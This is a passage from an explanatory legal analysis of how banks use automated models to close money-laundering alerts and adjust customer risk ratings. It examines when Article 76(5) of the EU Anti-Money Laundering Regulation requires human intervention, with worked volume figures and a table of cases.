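The American rule does more for people who would never complain. In the earlier example, only 50 of the 500 wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, but if a US lender put its reasons in the refusal letter, all 500 applicants would receive them. EU legislators could have required both reasons in every refusal letter and a reviewer on request.

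### How money-laundering alerts reach an analyst

Banks must monitor customers' transactions for signs of *money laundering* (disguising the proceeds of crime) and report suspicions to a national financial intelligence unit. People can't review every payment, so banks have long used software to select which ones a person sees.

The software usually starts with rules, which banks call scenarios. A scenario might raise an alert when a customer deposits nearly £10,000 in cash three times in ten days, or when an account receives money from 20 strangers and sends it abroad the same afternoon. Statistical models can also compare customers. The European Banking Authority, which works towards consistent bank supervision across the EU, describes banks using AI to profile customers from their behaviour and transactions and to group similar customers, which can reveal patterns that are not obvious (EBA,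 2025).

An analyst then looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking association, surveyed 19 banks, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

The share of false alarms may not have been exactly 96%, because several alerts can lead to one report, and an analyst can wrongly close an alert about a real criminal. The figures are also old and come from an industry with an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. Still, they help explain why banks want a second model to sort the alerts that the first system raises.

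The second model typically learns from analysts' past decisions and estimates how likely each new alert is to deserve a report. For example, a bank might have 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 deserve a report. The model closes the 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts, including 30 that a careful analyst would have reported, and sends the other 4,000 to analysts. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, the analysts' monthly work falls from about 3,300 hours to 1,300. The share of alerts they review that deserve a report rises from 4% to about 9%.

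Some banks may prefer a model that only ranks alerts, because it seems safer. If analysts have time for only 4,000 of the 10,000 alerts, the rest still go unread. But managers and inspectors can see a growing backlog, whereas closed alerts look like finished work.

If overworked analysts closed every alert about small restaurants without much thought, a model trained on their decisions will learn to close those alerts too. The bank is unlikely to discover this from complaints, because a money launderer whose alert is closed has no reason to object. Data protection law does little about it either, since closing the alert benefits the customer. The victims of the underlying crime are harmed, but they have no claim under Article 22.

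### Article 76(5): a person for every change in scrutiny

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, addresses automated decisions directly in *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). Paragraph 5 lets banks and other firms covered by the regulation adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI, on three conditions:

- the system uses only data obtained under the regulation's chapter on *customer due diligence*, the checks that firms make on who their customers are and what they do;
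- certain decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate;
- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

The second condition covers any decision to start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or "to increase or decrease the extent" of due diligence. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to sorting only through its effects on a person, but Article 76(5) requires human involvement even when software decides only how closely a bank should look at a customer and the customer never notices.

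"Human intervention" must mean more than a review on request, because the third condition already lets the customer challenge the decision. The words "any decision" make it hard to argue that carefully reviewing some customers' cases is enough. Article 76(5) does not specify when the person must act, but since the aim is to ensure an accurate decision, the safest time is before the decision takes effect.

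Article 76(5) applies equally to automatic approvals and refusals, whereas ETIAS and Germany's insurance law treat automatic approvals more leniently. An online bank whose software accepts new customers automatically will need a person to intervene in those decisions.

Article 76 may also apply to the cautious lender from the running example. It concerns data that firms process to prevent money laundering, so it should not govern the assessment of whether an applicant can repay. But most consumer lenders must also check their customers for money-laundering risk before they lend. If software completes that check and accepts all 6,000 applicants whom the lender's system has already approved, each acceptance is a decision to enter a business relationship. Staff review at five minutes per person would take 500 hours and cost £100,000 at the earlier rate of £200 an hour.

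### Whether closing an alert needs a person

Article 76(5) does not mention alerts, so the answer depends on what the software changes when it closes one.

| What the software does on its own | Does it need human intervention under Article 76(5)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a customer into a higher or lower risk class that changes the checks on her | Yes | It increases or decreases due diligence |
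| Stops a scenario from raising alerts about a customer for six months | Probably | The bank monitors her less |
| Raises an alert for an analyst to read | Probably not | It asks a person to decide |
| Closes an alert and leaves the customer's monitoring as it was | Probably not | The extent of due diligence stays the same |
| Blocks one payment by an existing customer | Unclear | An "occasional transaction" is one outside a business relationship |

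There is a reasonable argument that the requirement for human intervention covers every closed alert. The European Union (2024) lists more frequent controls and "selecting patterns of transactions that need further examination" among the regulation's stricter measures. An alert selects transactions for examination. If raising an alert increases due diligence, closing it reduces due diligence again, which requires a person to intervene.

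But if raising an alert counted as an increase, a bank would need human intervention in every alert its software raised, even though alerts are meant to bring in a person. Alerts are also the normal product of monitoring, which is part of ordinary due diligence. The better reading is that closing a single alert falls outside Article 76(5) if the bank goes on monitoring the customer exactly as before.

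That exemption is narrower than it looks. Many banks use the results of alerts to update the customer's risk rating. If three automatically closed alerts move a shopkeeper from medium to low risk, and the bank then checks her account once a year instead of every quarter, software has decreased the bank's due diligence on her. A court might reach the same conclusion if a model closed every alert about her for two years, even if her rating never changed, because in practice nobody was monitoring her. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in SCHUFA.

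Even if Article 76(5) doesn't apply to a payment block, Article 22 of the GDPR still may, as it can to an account freeze. A gap in the money-laundering rules therefore doesn't necessarily allow a bank's software to block payments without human review.

### The objection on volume

Banks complain that they already spend large sums on alerts that help nobody. The Bank Policy Institute's survey found that, at the median bank with such records, 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, fewer than two alerts in a thousand led to an inquiry. Requiring a person to read the least promising alerts would take time away from more promising ones.

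Article 76(5) creates a similar difficulty with risk ratings. In draft standards published in February 2026, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority stresses that firms must adjust their due diligence to each customer's risk (AMLA, 2026). Suppose a bank rescores its two million customers every month and finds that 1% should move to a different class. Spending ten minutes on each of these 20,000 changes would take about 3,300 hours a month, the work of some 22 full-time staff.

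A bank could reduce the number of adjustments that need a person by rescoring customers only once a year, or by making its risk classes so wide that few customers move between them. Both would satisfy Article 76(5), but they would make the bank slower to notice a change in a customer's behaviour. This drawback of requiring a person for every adjustment is more serious for increases in scrutiny, which a bank may need to make quickly, than for decreases, which can usually wait.

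Supervisors have responded to complaints about volume mainly by letting firms spend less effort on weak cases. In October 2025 FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, and the federal banking regulators confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, so an analyst who finds an innocent explanation can simply close the alert. The EU regulation also lets firms set priorities, and Article 69 requires them to do so where necessary when they assess suspicious activity. But the regulation will also require them to keep a record of each assessment, even if they report nothing.

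Neither answer settles whether software may close the alert. The American clarification reduces the paperwork for each decision, which helps human analysts but may leave a bank with no written reasons to use in checking or training its second model. The European duty to keep records costs more but gives auditors something to examine.

Supervisors have been less specific about credit. In November 2025, the EBA reported that it found no significant contradictions between EU banking law and the AI Act, which classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The same month, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that include human oversight among the controls it expects from financial firms, in proportion to the risk. Neither supervisor specified how many credit refusals a lender's officers should read.

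Until AMLA or a court explains Article 76(5), a bank can reduce its legal risk by letting software close weak alerts only if the result does not affect the customer's risk rating, and by having a person confirm each change to that rating. The bank would still need to sample the closed alerts. If analysts read 600 of the 6,000 each month, they should find about three of the 30 that deserved a report, and those three may show which kinds of customer the model tends to miss.
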